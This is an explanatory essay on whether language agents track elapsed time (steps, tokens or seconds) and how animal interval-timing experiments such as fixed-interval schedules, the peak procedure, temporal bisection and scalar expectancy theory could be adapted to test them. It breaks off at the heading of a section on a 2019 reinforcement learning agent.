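# Testing language agents' sense of elapsed time with animal timing experiments

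## What an agent can track, and why asking it is a weak test

Interval timing is the ability to track durations, usually of seconds to minutes in animals, and to act on them. Psychologists measure it in rats and pigeons from when the animals act, since an animal cannot report how long a wait seemed. The same experiments might suit language agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents now spend minutes or hours on a single task, often under a deadline or a budget. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) describe a user who asks for one hour of work. A poorly calibrated agent might overrun a hard limit on computing costs, or stop after ten minutes and sleep for the other fifty.

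Suppose an agent is 40 steps into repairing a program when its user asks how long it has been working, and it answers "about 25 minutes". Pigeons can't answer such a question, so being able to ask an agent seems convenient for the experimenter, but how useful the answer is depends on where the agent got it.

### Steps, tokens and seconds

The agent could be tracking steps, tokens or wall-clock time. A step is one cycle in which the agent acts and receives a result, such as running a command and getting the output. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one, and the length of the agent's transcript in tokens is another measure of how far along it is. Wall-clock time is real time in seconds, as measured by an outside clock. Three runs of 40 steps each, with invented but ordinary figures, show how these measures can diverge.

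| Run | Steps | Tokens in transcript | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short commands, short results | 40 | 10,000 | 2 minutes |
| B: a long file comes back at every step | 40 | 100,000 | 4 minutes |
| C: as A, but one command starts a 58-minute test suite | 40 | 10,000 | 60 minutes |

An agent that estimated elapsed time from the number of steps would give the same answer for all three runs. An agent that used the number of tokens would judge B to be by far the longest and could not tell A from C, although C took thirty times as long as A.

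In everyday work the three mostly rise together, so ordinary use reveals little. How closely they rise together depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and decides what enters its context. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko correlated the number of visible events in the transcript with the true runtime. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 0.52 in Codex, OpenAI's. In Claude Code, an agent that only counted events would therefore seem to track time fairly well.

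### How a language model receives its past

A person who works for an hour is present for the whole hour. A language model relates to its own past differently, and this difference determines which of the three quantities it could track.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works. The harness sends the model a text containing the instructions and the user's request. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the text, and sends the whole text again. At step 40 of run A, the model therefore receives the original instructions plus 39 earlier cycles (about 9,750 tokens) as one document. Each request is stateless, so the server need not keep anything from the previous one. The server usually keeps a cache to reuse computation on unchanged text, but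 the cache holds no record of how long ago that computation took place.

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Bolin explains that when the transcript of a long task in Codex passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a smaller list of items that represents the conversation so far. After this compaction, an agent at step 200 may have a transcript no longer than the one it had at step 30, so the transcript's length is a misleading guide to how long the task has run.

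Within the text, order needs a mechanism of its own. Attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others, is blind to order by itself. As Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows, shuffling the input merely shuffles the output in the same way. Models therefore add a position encoding. In rotary encoding, a widely used kind, the model rotates the vectors it compares by an angle proportional to their positions. If a query vector *q* sits at position *m* and a key vector *k* at position *n*, their match score after rotation is

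*q*ᵀ *R*((*n* − *m*)*θ*) *k*,

where *R* is a rotation and *θ* a fixed frequency. The two absolute positions drop out and only the distance between them is left. A model uses many frequencies at once, and Li compares the pairs of dimensions in the older sine-and-cosine scheme, which has the same spread of frequencies, to clocks that run at different speeds. In an example with eight dimensions there are four frequencies: 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The fastest clock comes round every 6 tokens or so, the slowest every 6,300.

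These clocks advance once per token. If the test suite in run C delays the next token by 58 minutes, they advance exactly as far as they would after a millisecond, and nothing else in the model changes during the delay. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's operation into an active state, from the processing of input to the end of generation, and a standby state with no computation. In the paper's example, one user thinks for a long time and types a few words, while another pastes in a long passage within a second. The model receives few tokens in the first case and many in the second, and the length of the wait doesn't affect it in either case.

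During the active state, elapsed time is proportional to the number of tokens generated, provided the generation speed stays fixed. Wang and colleagues write this as wall-clock time = tokens × seconds per token. A model that knew its own speed could therefore convert tokens into time, but the speed depends on the deployment and does not appear in the text. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives these times for 200 tokens of code: 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through a provider's API with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some providers now offer the same model at several speeds.

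The transcript carries steps and tokens, at least until a compaction. Steps appear as a repeated pattern of calls and results that a model could count, and token distances enter through the position encoding. Seconds are missing unless the input contains an explicit clock, which is anything that states time or progress, such as a timestamp, a step number or a token count. Some explicit clocks are deliberate. In one condition of *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), the host system put the date, the time and the words "2 minutes passed" in front of the user's message. Most are accidental, as when a test program prints how many seconds it took, or when the times shown in an early and a late file listing differ by the time that passed between them. Every log that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained such cues, and many agents searched their own transcripts for them.

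A model may not use a quantity that is available to it. Li makes this point about position encodings, whose structure helps a model only if it has learned in training to use that structure. Whether agents keep a running measure of an episode has to be tested, and the quickest test would be to ask them.

### What the agent's answer is worth

A self-report is a model's own statement about its state, such as an estimate of how long it has worked. The agent could have reached the same answer, "about 25 minutes", in at least three ways. It could have counted its steps, subtracted one timestamp from another, or produced the sort of figure people give after repairing a program, since a model's training text contains many remarks about how long jobs take.

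The first reason *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives for discounting models' self-reports is that models learned from human texts full of self-descriptions. This is called the gaming problem, in which a marker of a mental property stops being informative once it is common in the training data. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, adds that a self-report is hard to distinguish from an inference any observer could make from the same text. He also points out that models get no direct feedback on their internal states during training, so they aren't taught to report those states correctly.

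In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o answered "30 seconds" after tasks that had run for ten minutes. But even a correct answer would be weak evidence that an agent senses elapsed time. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) separates accuracy from grounding, which requires that the internal state cause the report. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training data included that statement, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, an agent may correctly answer "25 minutes" by subtracting the file dates at either end of the transcript, which is useful but relies on an explicit clock.

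Asking a model about an internal state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate four of their own states, including happiness and focus, from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with readings from probes, which are directions in a model's internal activity that separate, for example, happy text from sad text. Where the two were reliably and positively related, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while the reading from just after it explained 13.6%. The question shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last response. The study covered only moods in small models, of 1 to 27 billion parameters. It doesn't show whether a question about elapsed time would disturb an internal count of steps,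 but it would be rash to assume that such a question has no effect.

Self-reports can still be useful. Geiping trained models to answer questions about their own workings, such as which internal sub-network a given word had activated most, and the models learned to do it. Other researchers have planted a concept in a model's internal activity and found that large models sometimes detect it. In both cases the experimenter knows the internal state independently and can check the report against it. An agent's unprompted guess about its working time has no such check.

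### Human-like answers about time

Even if a model's answers show the characteristic errors people make when judging durations, it may not have anything like a human clock. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) gives the best reason not to infer such a clock from those errors.

The study turned five temporal illusions from psychology into 6,684 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Emily spends the evening polishing silverware, ironing tablecloths and setting places in one story, and lying on the floor watching the ceiling fan spin in the other. The question states that the two events lasted equally long and asks which felt longer for Emily. The psychology literature predicts that watching the fan will feel longer. Other pairs contrast a familiar task with an unfamiliar one, a uniform sequence with one containing an odd item, a calm scene with a tense one, or steps in the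 right order with steps in the wrong order. A second version of each question asks which story felt longer to the reader. Sixty people answered 25 questions each, drawn from 250 hand-edited pairs, and 14 models answered questions on the same material.

People showed the predicted effect in 7 of the 10 combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The models showed every effect that people showed, in the same direction and usually more strongly. On average, the proportion of choices that matched the literature's prediction was 0.17 higher for the models than for people. For the illusion in Emily's story, the proportions were 0.70 for people and 0.84 for the models. Three of the five effects hardly changed when Bao and Srikumar removed the words that gave the manipulation away, so crude word-matching does not explain all of the models' results.

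Each of the 14 models worked from a description of an evening, without living through one, and from a good knowledge of how people judge such evenings. Bao and Srikumar likewise say that a model predicts what would feel longer to a person and does not reproduce how an internal timing mechanism would behave. Their human participants also judged described intervals, but they could draw on memories of dull evenings. To explain why the models showed larger effects than people, Bao and Srikumar suggest that noise may weaken the human effects, or that a model gives the majority's answer where a single participant would sometimes disagree.

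If models can produce the textbook pattern of human time distortion from text alone, then a textbook pattern in what an agent writes about time is no evidence that the agent measures elapsed time. Textbooks also describe scalar variability, the best-known regularity in animal timing, in which the spread of timed responses grows in proportion to the interval, so the same doubt applies to it.

### Calendar time is a different subject

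A related finding invites the same mistake in a more mathematical form. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million pairs in all. In the larger models, years became harder to tell apart the further they lay from a reference point near the present. The measure of distance that best fitted most of the models was logarithmic. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of a reference year *R*, it is

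*d* = | log |*R* − *i*| − log |*R* − *j*| |.

When the reference year *R* is 2025, the years 2015 and 2005 are 0.69 apart in natural logarithms, while 1625 and 1615 are 0.025 apart, although both pairs span a decade. This is the Weber–Fechner law, under which perceived differences depend on ratios. It holds roughly for human judgments of loudness, weight and number. Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year; their separate estimates for individual models ranged from 2010 to 2024. They also found a broadly similar uneven structure in three embedding models, which turn text into vectors that represent its meaning. They conclude that the training text already contains the raw material for the curve.

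The curve describes how the model judges historical years. Each rating came from a question that named two years, and the task didn't require the model to track elapsed steps, tokens or seconds. A model can compress the years of the sixteenth century in its ratings and still behave the same at its tenth step as at its fortieth.

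## How rats and pigeons are tested for timing

A rat in a timing experiment sits in a small chamber with a lever and a food tray; a pigeon faces a key that it can peck. The experimenter decides when a response will bring food and records the time of each response. These times are the only evidence of whether the animal is keeping time, so the rule for giving food must lead an animal that keeps time to respond differently from one that doesn't.

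### The fixed-interval schedule

The oldest such rule is the fixed-interval schedule, which gives food for the first response after a set interval. With an interval of 60 seconds, a peck 20 seconds after the last food has no effect. A peck at 63 seconds brings food, and the next interval begins. Nothing in the chamber signals that the 60 seconds are up. B. F. Skinner described the schedule in 1938. According to *About Skinner and time* (Lejeune, Richelle and Wearden, 2006), he was then more interested in how fast his rats pressed the lever than in when.

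After tens of sessions, animals respond little early in the interval and much more towards its end. Gibbon (1977), in *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing*, reanalysed several experiments of this kind. In one, Schneider's pigeons pecked at a very low rate until about two thirds of the interval had passed, then switched abruptly to a high rate that lasted until the food came. The time of this switch, called the break point, increased in proportion to the interval. On logarithmic axes, the average break point of six birds rose with a slope of 0.996, where exact proportionality would give 1. In another experiment, Dews trained pigeons on intervals from 30 seconds to 50 minutes. When he plotted the pecking rate as a fraction of the final rate against time as a fraction of the interval, the curves for all the intervals lay on top of one another.

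Pigeons also use an external clock if they have one. Ferster and Skinner showed a dark slit on the key that changed size as the interval passed. The birds soon pecked only in the last moments before food, far more precisely than on the plain schedule. When the slit kept cycling but no food came, their pecking kept following the slit for a long time. The precision came from reading the slit, an explicit clock as defined in the last section.

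A drawback of the schedule is that the record of each interval stops when food arrives. A bird that expects food at 60 seconds would therefore produce the same curve as one that pecks faster and faster until food interrupts it.

### The peak procedure

The peak procedure, which Catania introduced in 1970 and Roberts developed in 1981, removes that drawback. Lejeune and colleagues list three changes to the fixed-interval schedule: a signal such as a light or tone marks each trial, gaps of varying length separate the trials, and some trials, called probe trials, run to at least twice the trained interval and end without food.

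*Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* (De Corte, Akdoğan and Balsam, 2022) describes a typical timing test for rats. A light comes on, and on most trials the first press after 30 seconds turns it off and delivers food. On probe trials, the light stays on for 90 to 120 seconds whatever the rat does. A well-trained rat on a probe trial waits, presses steadily for a while around the 30-second mark, and then stops.

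Suppose that on one probe trial the rat starts pressing at 20 seconds (the start time) and stops at 42 seconds (the stop time). The spread is the difference, 22 seconds. The middle of the run, 31 seconds, is a fair guess at when the rat expected food. All of these values vary slightly from trial to trial. Averaging the response rate over many probe trials gives a bell-shaped curve, and the time of its highest point is the peak time. The curve rises and falls gradually because the runs start and stop at different moments, not because the rat gradually speeds up and slows down within a trial.

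The height of the curve, called the peak rate, measures how vigorously the animal responds. Roberts had shown that peak rate and peak time vary independently, so a drug that makes a rat press more without disturbing its timing should raise the curve without shifting its peak in time. Miller, McAuley and Pang (2006) rely on this independence to interpret drug effects.

Start and stop times should also be analyzed separately because animals learn them separately. *Acquisition of Peak Responding*, a study of mice on the peak procedure, found firm control over the start of responding early in training, while control over the stop appeared later and abruptly. A mouse that starts on time but never stops may have learned the interval and lack only experience of trials without food.

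*A multilayer drift‐diffusion broadcast model* (Balcı, 2026) lists the regularities in trained animals' timing that any theory has to reproduce. Late starts tend to go with late stops and with short runs. Stop times vary less, relative to their mean, than start times do.

### Interrupting the signal

Once a rat has learned that food comes 30 seconds after a light goes on, the experimenter can turn the light off partway through a probe trial to see how the gap affects the rat's timing. If the light goes off at 15 seconds and comes back on at 25, there are three possible results. If the rat's internal clock keeps running during the gap, responding should peak 30 seconds after the light first came on. If the clock pauses, 15 seconds remain when the light returns, so the peak should come at 40 seconds. If the clock resets, the full 30 seconds remain, so the peak should come at 55 seconds.

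In an experiment by Roberts and Church, rats behaved as though they stopped their clocks during gaps and added together the durations before and after. Meck (2001), in *Interval Timing and Genomics*, says that mice process time as if with a stopwatch that can run, stop and reset. A clock could also pause but lose part of its reading during the gap, which would put the peak between 40 and 55 seconds.

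### Temporal bisection

In temporal bisection, the animal judges an interval that the experimenter has presented, rather than producing one by waiting as in the procedures so far. Church and Deluty's 1977 experiment with rats is the usual reference. *A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes* (Meck and Church, 1983) describes a version in full. A noise lasts either 2 or 8 seconds, and when it ends, two levers slide into the chamber. The left lever brings food after a 2-second noise and the right lever after an 8-second one. Once the rat reliably chooses the correct lever, the experimenter mixes in noises of intermediate length, for which neither lever brings food, and plots how often the rat chooses the "long" lever at each length.

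The curve climbs from near 0 to near 1. The length at which it crosses one half is the bisection point, and its steepness shows how finely the animal discriminates. Meck and Church measured the steepness as half the difference between the length called long on 25% of trials and the length called long on 75%. Dividing this by the bisection point gives the Weber fraction. If the two lengths are 3 and 5 seconds and the bisection point is 4 seconds, the Weber fraction is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. It is named after Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference between two stimuli is a constant fraction of their size. Some authors also use "Weber fraction" for the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of timed responses divided by their mean. For bell-shaped errors, Meck and Church's measure is about two thirds of the CV.

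Stubbs ran the most thorough early test of Weber's law for time in animals. His pigeons learned to peck one key after lights of 1 to 5 seconds and another after lights of 6 to 10 seconds. He then made every duration twice as long, later four times as long as at first, and finally returned to the original set. Gibbon replotted one bird's choices against each duration divided by the shortest in its set, and the curves for the different sets coincided. The bird made the same choices after a 12-second light in the quadrupled set as after a 3-second light in the original one. The other two birds gave similar results.

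Unrewarded intermediate trials can disrupt the choices they are meant to measure. In Meck and Church's first experiment, the rats learned that signals of 4 seconds or four sounds were never rewarded, and by the second test session their choices on these trials were only weakly related to the signal. In the next experiment, Meck and Church included unambiguous rewarded signals along with the unrewarded ones and got stable curves.

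### Why a bisection point of 4 seconds does not show logarithmic time

Rats trained on 2 and 8 seconds split their choices evenly at about 4 seconds, which is the geometric mean, √(2 × 8), rather than at the arithmetic mean of 5. *Bisection of temporal intervals by pigeons* reports that pigeons in a different task, which could move from a shorter fixed interval to a longer one, also moved at the geometric mean of the two.

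The natural first explanation was that animals perceive time on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so 4 seconds is halfway between 2 and 8 seconds. An animal that chose the nearer remembered signal would therefore switch at 4 seconds.

This reading assumes that "nearer" means a smaller difference. An animal with an ordinary linear clock could compare by ratio instead. Meck and Church write the rule as follows, with *n* for the current clock reading and *m*ₛ and *m*ₗ for the remembered readings of the short and long signals. The rat chooses "long" if

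*m*ₗ / *n* < *n* / *m*ₛ, that is, if *n* > √(*m*ₛ *m*ₗ).

A clock that counted time linearly rather than logarithmically, at five ticks a second, would store 10 ticks for the short signal and 40 for the long one. The switch would still come at √(10 × 40) = 20 ticks, which is 4 seconds.

Other ways of comparing durations give different bisection points. If the animal compares plain differences, the same linear clock gives 5 seconds. If it divides each difference by the remembered duration, the bisection point is where (*t* − 2)/2 = (8 − *t*)/8, which is 3.2 seconds, the harmonic mean. Because a bisection point depends on both the clock and the comparison, it cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires a task in which a linear and a logarithmic clock would lead to different choices, such as one where the animal has to subtract the elapsed time from a total.

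### Scalar variability

Both Dews's overlapping curves and Stubbs's are cases of scalar variability. Gibbon stated it in terms of a hypothetical timer for one unit of time with mean *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁. For an interval *T*,

mean: *μ*(*T*) = *μ*₁*T*
standard deviation: *σ*(*T*) = *σ*₁*T*
coefficient of variation: *γ* = *σ*(*T*)/*μ*(*T*) = *σ*₁/*μ*₁, the same for every *T*.

The whole distribution of responses obeys the rule, not only its mean and spread. If *f* is the distribution for the unit timer, the distribution for *T* is (1/*T*) *f*(*x*/*T*), which is the same shape stretched by a factor of *T*. Dividing every response time by *T* undoes the stretching, so the curves for different intervals overlap. *What is all the noise about in interval timing?* (Oprisan and Buhusi, 2014) shows this for rats that timed 30 and 90 seconds on the peak procedure. In seconds, the 90-second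 curve is three times as wide as the 30-second curve. The two overlap when the times are divided by 30 and 90 and each curve's response rates are divided by its maximum rate.

Many mechanisms would get the mean right, including any that learns from reward. Few would also make the spread grow in proportion to the interval, so that an error of 3 seconds at 30 seconds becomes an error of 9 seconds at 90.

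### Scalar expectancy theory

Gibbon proposed scalar expectancy theory to explain the pattern. In its first form, the animal estimates that food will come at time *x* and its expectancy at time *t* is *H*/(*x* − *t*), where *H* stands for how much the food is worth. Expectancy grows as the remaining time shrinks. The animal compares its present expectancy with the one it had at the start, *H*/*x*, and begins to respond when the ratio *x*/(*x* − *t*) reaches a threshold *b*. Solving for *t* gives the break point:

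*y* = (1 − 1/*b*) *x*.

With *b* = 3, responding begins two thirds of the way through the interval, whether it lasts 30 seconds or 50 minutes. Because *H* has dropped out, the theory also predicts that a larger or tastier reward won't change the break point.

In 1984 Gibbon, Church and Meck presented the theory as a machine with separate parts. A pacemaker emits pulses, and when the signal comes on, a switch closes and lets them through to an accumulator, which counts them. When food arrives, the count goes into long-term memory. On later trials a comparison stage checks the running count *n* against a count *m* drawn from that memory. Oprisan and Buhusi point out that Treisman had suggested much the same design for people two decades earlier.

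Under the comparison rule for the peak procedure, the animal responds while the relative distance |*n* − *m*|/*m* between the current count *n* and the remembered count *m* is below a threshold. If the remembered count is equivalent to 30 seconds and the threshold is 0.3, the animal starts responding at 21 seconds and stops at 39.

Trial-to-trial variation in these parts produces the regularities in Balcı's list. If the animal draws a memory of 33 seconds instead of 30, it starts at 23.1 seconds and stops at 42.9, so both times shift later. If the memory stays at 30 seconds but the threshold loosens to 0.4, the animal starts earlier, at 18 seconds, and stops later, at 42, so early starts go with long runs and late starts with short ones. Starts also vary more than stops in relative terms, because a 3-second shift is 14% of a 21-second start time but only 8% of a 39-second stop time.

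### Four noise signatures

A timing mechanism can go wrong at any of these stages, and different errors grow differently with the interval. An experimenter can therefore use the responses alone to rule out mechanisms. The arithmetic is the same whether *T* is measured in seconds, steps or tokens.

An exact counter responds at its target every time. Its standard deviation is zero at every *T*, and so is its CV.

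Constant error has the same absolute size at every interval, as when an animal times perfectly but takes a varying amount of time to reach the lever. The standard deviation is a fixed number *a*, so the CV is *a*/*T*, and doubling the interval halves the CV. Gibbon calls this absolute timing.

A third pattern arises if the pacemaker emits pulses independently at random moments, on average *λ* per second, and the animal responds after *N* pulses. The wait is the sum of *N* independent gaps, each with mean 1/*λ* and variance 1/*λ*². The variances add, so the wait has mean *N*/*λ* = *T* and variance *N*/*λ*² = *T*/*λ*. Its standard deviation is √(*T*/*λ*), and its CV is 1/√(*λT*). The CV is smaller for longer intervals because they contain more pulses, whose errors partly cancel.

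Timing error grows in proportion to the interval when errors within a trial don't cancel. If the pacemaker runs 10% slow for a whole trial, every pulse comes late, so the response is 10% late at any interval. The same happens if memory stores the count multiplied by a random factor. For an interval *T*, the standard deviation is then *cT* and the CV is the constant *c*, a pattern called scalar variability.

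The table gives the CV under each kind of error, with the standard deviation in parentheses. All three noisy mechanisms are set to a standard deviation of 2 at *T* = 10, so they differ only in how the standard deviation grows with *T*.

| Source of error | CV formula | *T* = 10 | *T* = 20 | *T* = 40 | *T* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Constant error | *a*/*T* | 0.20 (2.0) | 0.10 (2.0) | 0.05 (2.0) | 0.025 (2.0) |
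| Independent pulses | 1/√(*λT*) | 0.20 (2.0) | 0.14 (2.8) | 0.10 (4.0) | 0.07 (5.7) |
| Proportional error | *c* | 0.20 (2.0) | 0.20 (4.0) | 0.20 (8.0) | 0.20 (16.0) |

At *T* = 10 the three noisy rows are identical, so testing a single interval cannot identify the source of the error. At *T* = 80 the largest CV is eight times the smallest. Gibbon also considered a case he called no timing, in which responses come a typical delay after the interval starts, regardless of its length. This case can be identified from the mean, which does not change with *T*.

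Gibbon's comparison with the pigeon data clearly favored proportional error. On logarithmic axes, the standard deviation should rise with interval length at a slope of 0 for constant error, 0.5 for independent pulses and 1 for proportional error. The two birds with full published distributions gave slopes of 1.11 and 1.19. Gibbon put the CV for fixed-interval responding at about 0.35. If random pulses were the only source of error, a CV of that size at 30 seconds would require about 8 pulses, or roughly one every 4 seconds. The same pacemaker would deliver about 800 pulses in 50 minutes, and the CV should have dropped to about 0.035, but no such drop occurred. In the later version of the theory, Gibbon therefore kept the random pacemaker but attributed most of the variance to memory and decision, as Oprisan and Buhusi explain.

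People can produce two of these signatures, depending on whether they count. Wearden's *Do Humans Possess an Internal Clock with Scalar Timing Properties?* reports CVs between 0.10 and 0.16, with no systematic trend, when people produced intervals without counting. When people count under their breath, the CV falls as the interval grows. This would be expected if each counted beat carries its own small error, since a long interval is then a sum of many beats. Experimenters studying human timing therefore have to stop their subjects from counting.

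Real mechanisms mix these signatures, which makes them harder to diagnose. An animal with a constant error of 1 second and a proportional error of 20% would show a CV of 0.54 at 2 seconds, 0.22 at 10 seconds and 0.20 at 80 seconds, so an experimenter who tested only the short intervals would miss the scalar part. A constant CV also fits more than one mechanism. A logarithmic clock with the same error everywhere would produce one, because an error of 0.2 in ln *T* is an error of roughly 20% in *T*. Experimenters can use the table to rule out an exact counter, or a clock of independent pulses at a fixed speed, but not to establish that an animal has the pacemaker and memory of Gibbon's theory.

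### Counting or timing

More sounds or lever presses usually take more time, so it can be hard to tell whether an animal is timing or counting. In 1958 Mechner required rats to press one lever 4, 8, 12 or 16 times before a press on a second lever would be rewarded. The rats switched levers after about the required number of presses, and the number varied more when the requirement was larger. But 16 presses take longer than 4, so the rats could have been switching after a certain time rather than a certain number of presses.

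One way to separate timing from counting is to change how fast the animal responds. When Mechner and Guevrekian deprived rats of water, the rats pressed faster but still switched after the same number of presses. Rats relying on time would have pressed more before switching. Another way is to insert a blackout of random length after each response. In one such experiment, pigeons did equally well with fixed blackouts, when they could use either time or number, and with random ones, when they could use only number.

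Meck and Church measured both timing and counting in the same animals. They trained ten rats to press the left lever after two bursts of noise over 2 seconds and the right lever after eight bursts over 8 seconds. During training, the rats could have used either the number of bursts or the duration to choose. In the test, Meck and Church held one cue at a neutral middle value and varied the other. Some test signals had four bursts and lasted from 2 to 8 seconds, while others lasted 4 seconds and had from two to eight bursts.

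The rats had learned both duration and number. When the number of bursts was fixed, their choices followed duration, with a bisection point of 4.07 seconds. When the duration was fixed, their choices followed number, with a bisection point of 4.02 bursts. The Weber fractions, 0.22 and 0.24, did not differ significantly.

To explain the match, Meck and Church proposed that the same pacemaker and accumulator handle both timing and counting, and that only the switch works differently. In the run mode, the switch closes when the signal starts and stays closed until it ends. In the stop mode, it closes only while sound is on, which would account for the rats that add up durations across a gap. In the event mode, each new sound closes it for the same short time, however long the sound lasts, so the total reflects the number of sounds.

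Two separate mechanisms could have equal Weber fractions by coincidence, and the next experiments tried to rule that out. Methamphetamine, which earlier work had shown to speed up rats' timing by about 10%, moved the bisection point for duration from 4.05 to 3.68 seconds and for number from 4.02 to 3.73 bursts. A faster pacemaker would cause both shifts, because each burst would let more pulses through. In a third experiment with four of the rats, Meck and Church filled the silences with mild electric shocks. The rats apparently counted across hearing and touch, because they classified signals of four noises and four shocks as "many" on 85% of trials, although four noises alone had been a borderline case.

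The fourth experiment tested the riskiest prediction. New rats with no training on number learned to tell a continuous noise of 2 seconds from one of 4 seconds. Then they heard trains of 10 to 20 one-second bursts. Every train contained at least 10 seconds of sound, far more than the longer training signal, so a rat that timed the sound should have answered "long" to every train. Instead, the rats' answers moved from "short" to "long" as the number of bursts rose, and crossed the midpoint at 14.1 bursts. The same rats bisected the continuous noises at 2.84 seconds, so one burst was equivalent to about 200 milliseconds of noise. It is hard to see why counts from a separate counter would convert into time at all, let alone so smoothly. However, Meck and Church chose the range of 10 to 20 bursts after a pilot study showed where the answers would change.

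The evidence that timing and counting share a mechanism is less clear in pigeons. Meck and Church themselves cite a study in which pigeons bisected durations near the geometric mean but bisected counts of their own responses at or below the harmonic mean, a difference they could not explain. In *Pigeons Flexibly Time or Count on Cue*, birds learned to peck after either a fixed time or a fixed number of light flashes, depending on the cue. Changing the cue halfway through a trial revealed that the birds had been keeping time while cued to count but had not been counting while cued to time. If timing and counting share a mechanism, that mechanism keeps time by default, at least in pigeons.

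### Keeping time by doing something

All of this assumes that the animal has something like an internal clock, but an older line of thought, going back to Skinner, explains timing without one. Between food deliveries, rats run and gnaw, and pigeons pace and flap their wings. If these activities come in a regular order and each takes about as long every time, the animal needs only to know what it is doing now. For example, a pigeon that always paces, then turns, then faces the feeder could peck whenever it faces the feeder. Its own behaviour would then serve as the clock, as was later suggested for artificial agents that time through their own movements.

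In the simplest version, each action triggers the next. Experimenters tested this idea by interfering with the actions. Dews broke up the pecking by changing the stimulus during fixed intervals, but pecking still increased as usual as the time for food approached. Others covered the floor bars that rats liked to nibble, put pigeons in cages too small to pace in, or gave rats wood blocks to chew. Lejeune and colleagues conclude from this work that such activities can improve timing but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

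Killeen and Fetterman's behavioural theory of timing, from 1988, is harder to dismiss. The animal passes through a series of states, each of which favours certain activities, and a pacemaker moves it from one state to the next. The animal learns which state it is usually in when food arrives and responds in that state. The pacemaker runs faster when food comes more often. If its speed is inversely proportional to the trained interval, the animal needs the same number of pulses, say 25, to reach the right state at 10 seconds as at 80. With random, independent pulses, the CV is then 1/√25 = 0.20 at both intervals, so variability is exactly scalar. If the pacemaker ran at a fixed speed, the CV would fall as the interval grew.

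Researchers can test Killeen and Fetterman's theory against Gibbon's by changing how often food comes while keeping one trained interval the same. If food becomes scarcer overall, Killeen and Fetterman's pacemaker should slow down and timing should become less precise, whereas under Gibbon's theory precision should stay the same. Whitaker, Lowe and Wearden looked for the predicted change in a large body of data from schedules that mixed two fixed intervals and found little sign of it.

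Machado's 1997 learning-to-time model replaces the pacemaker with a wave of activation, which starts at a signal or a food delivery and spreads from state to state, like water through a series of leaking tanks. Food strengthens the link between responding and whichever states are active then, and responses without food weaken it. The model can describe how timing develops during training, which Gibbon's theory does not cover. But it predicts that on a schedule mixing a short and a long interval, animals should always respond faster at the long one, because responses at the short one sometimes go unrewarded. Whitaker and colleagues found that this was often, but not always, true.

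Direct observation has produced evidence both for and against the idea that animals use their own behaviour as a clock. Fetterman, Killeen and Hall filmed rats and pigeons judging durations with the response devices in different places. An animal's behaviour during the signal predicted its choice better than the signal's actual duration did. The layout encourages this, because an animal that drifts from the "short" side to the "long" side during the signal can choose according to where it is standing. When they removed the difference in location, pigeons' behaviour no longer supported the idea. Gerbils' activities while they waited on a platform also varied in order from trial to trial and sometimes repeated. Animals seem to use their own behaviour as a clock when the task makes that easy and to manage without it otherwise. Researchers could not tell which they were doing from a record of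 presses alone.

### Where scalar variability fails

The CV is constant over a wide range of intervals, with very short intervals as one exception. Gibbon cites work by Kristofferson in which human timing below about half a second had a constant absolute error, as in the second row of the table. Animal experiments seldom go below 1 or 2 seconds, so they would have missed any such region. A study of rats by Church, Getty and Lerner also found some deviation toward the pattern for independent pulses, though it otherwise supported Weber's law.

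At long intervals, the CV tends to rise. In 1991 Lejeune and Wearden compared fixed-interval responding in species ranging from a freshwater turtle to the cat. Within each species, the CV was roughly constant over a range of intervals, but it increased when the intervals became very long. It also differed considerably between species. Gibbon's own data show a hint of the same increase. The CV was flat for one of his two birds, but for the other it rose with a slope of 0.17 on logarithmic axes. He describes this slope as slight, but it means the CV grows by nearly half for every tenfold increase in the interval.

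How well animals appear to time also depends on the task. Rats and pigeons show orderly timing on fixed intervals of nearly an hour. But when only responses spaced at least a set time apart earn food, they have difficulty once the required pause exceeds about 30 seconds to a minute. Their internal clocks are very unlikely to be that much worse in one task than in the other. Gibbon's explanation is that food encourages rapid responding as well as correctly spaced responding, and that these two tendencies conflict more as the required pause grows.

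Platt argued that such failures should generally be treated as interference from some other process, not as evidence against the law. The argument is convincing for spaced responding, where the same species does well on another task. But if it were applied to every deviation, no evidence could count against the law. The rising CVs at long fixed intervals are harder to explain this way, because the law did best on the fixed-interval task. Dragoi and colleagues' model has no clock, only competition between the rewarded response and everything else the animal might do. Lejeune and colleagues note that on this point it may fit the data better than Gibbon's theory.

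## A 2019 reinforcement learning agent that reproduced intervals

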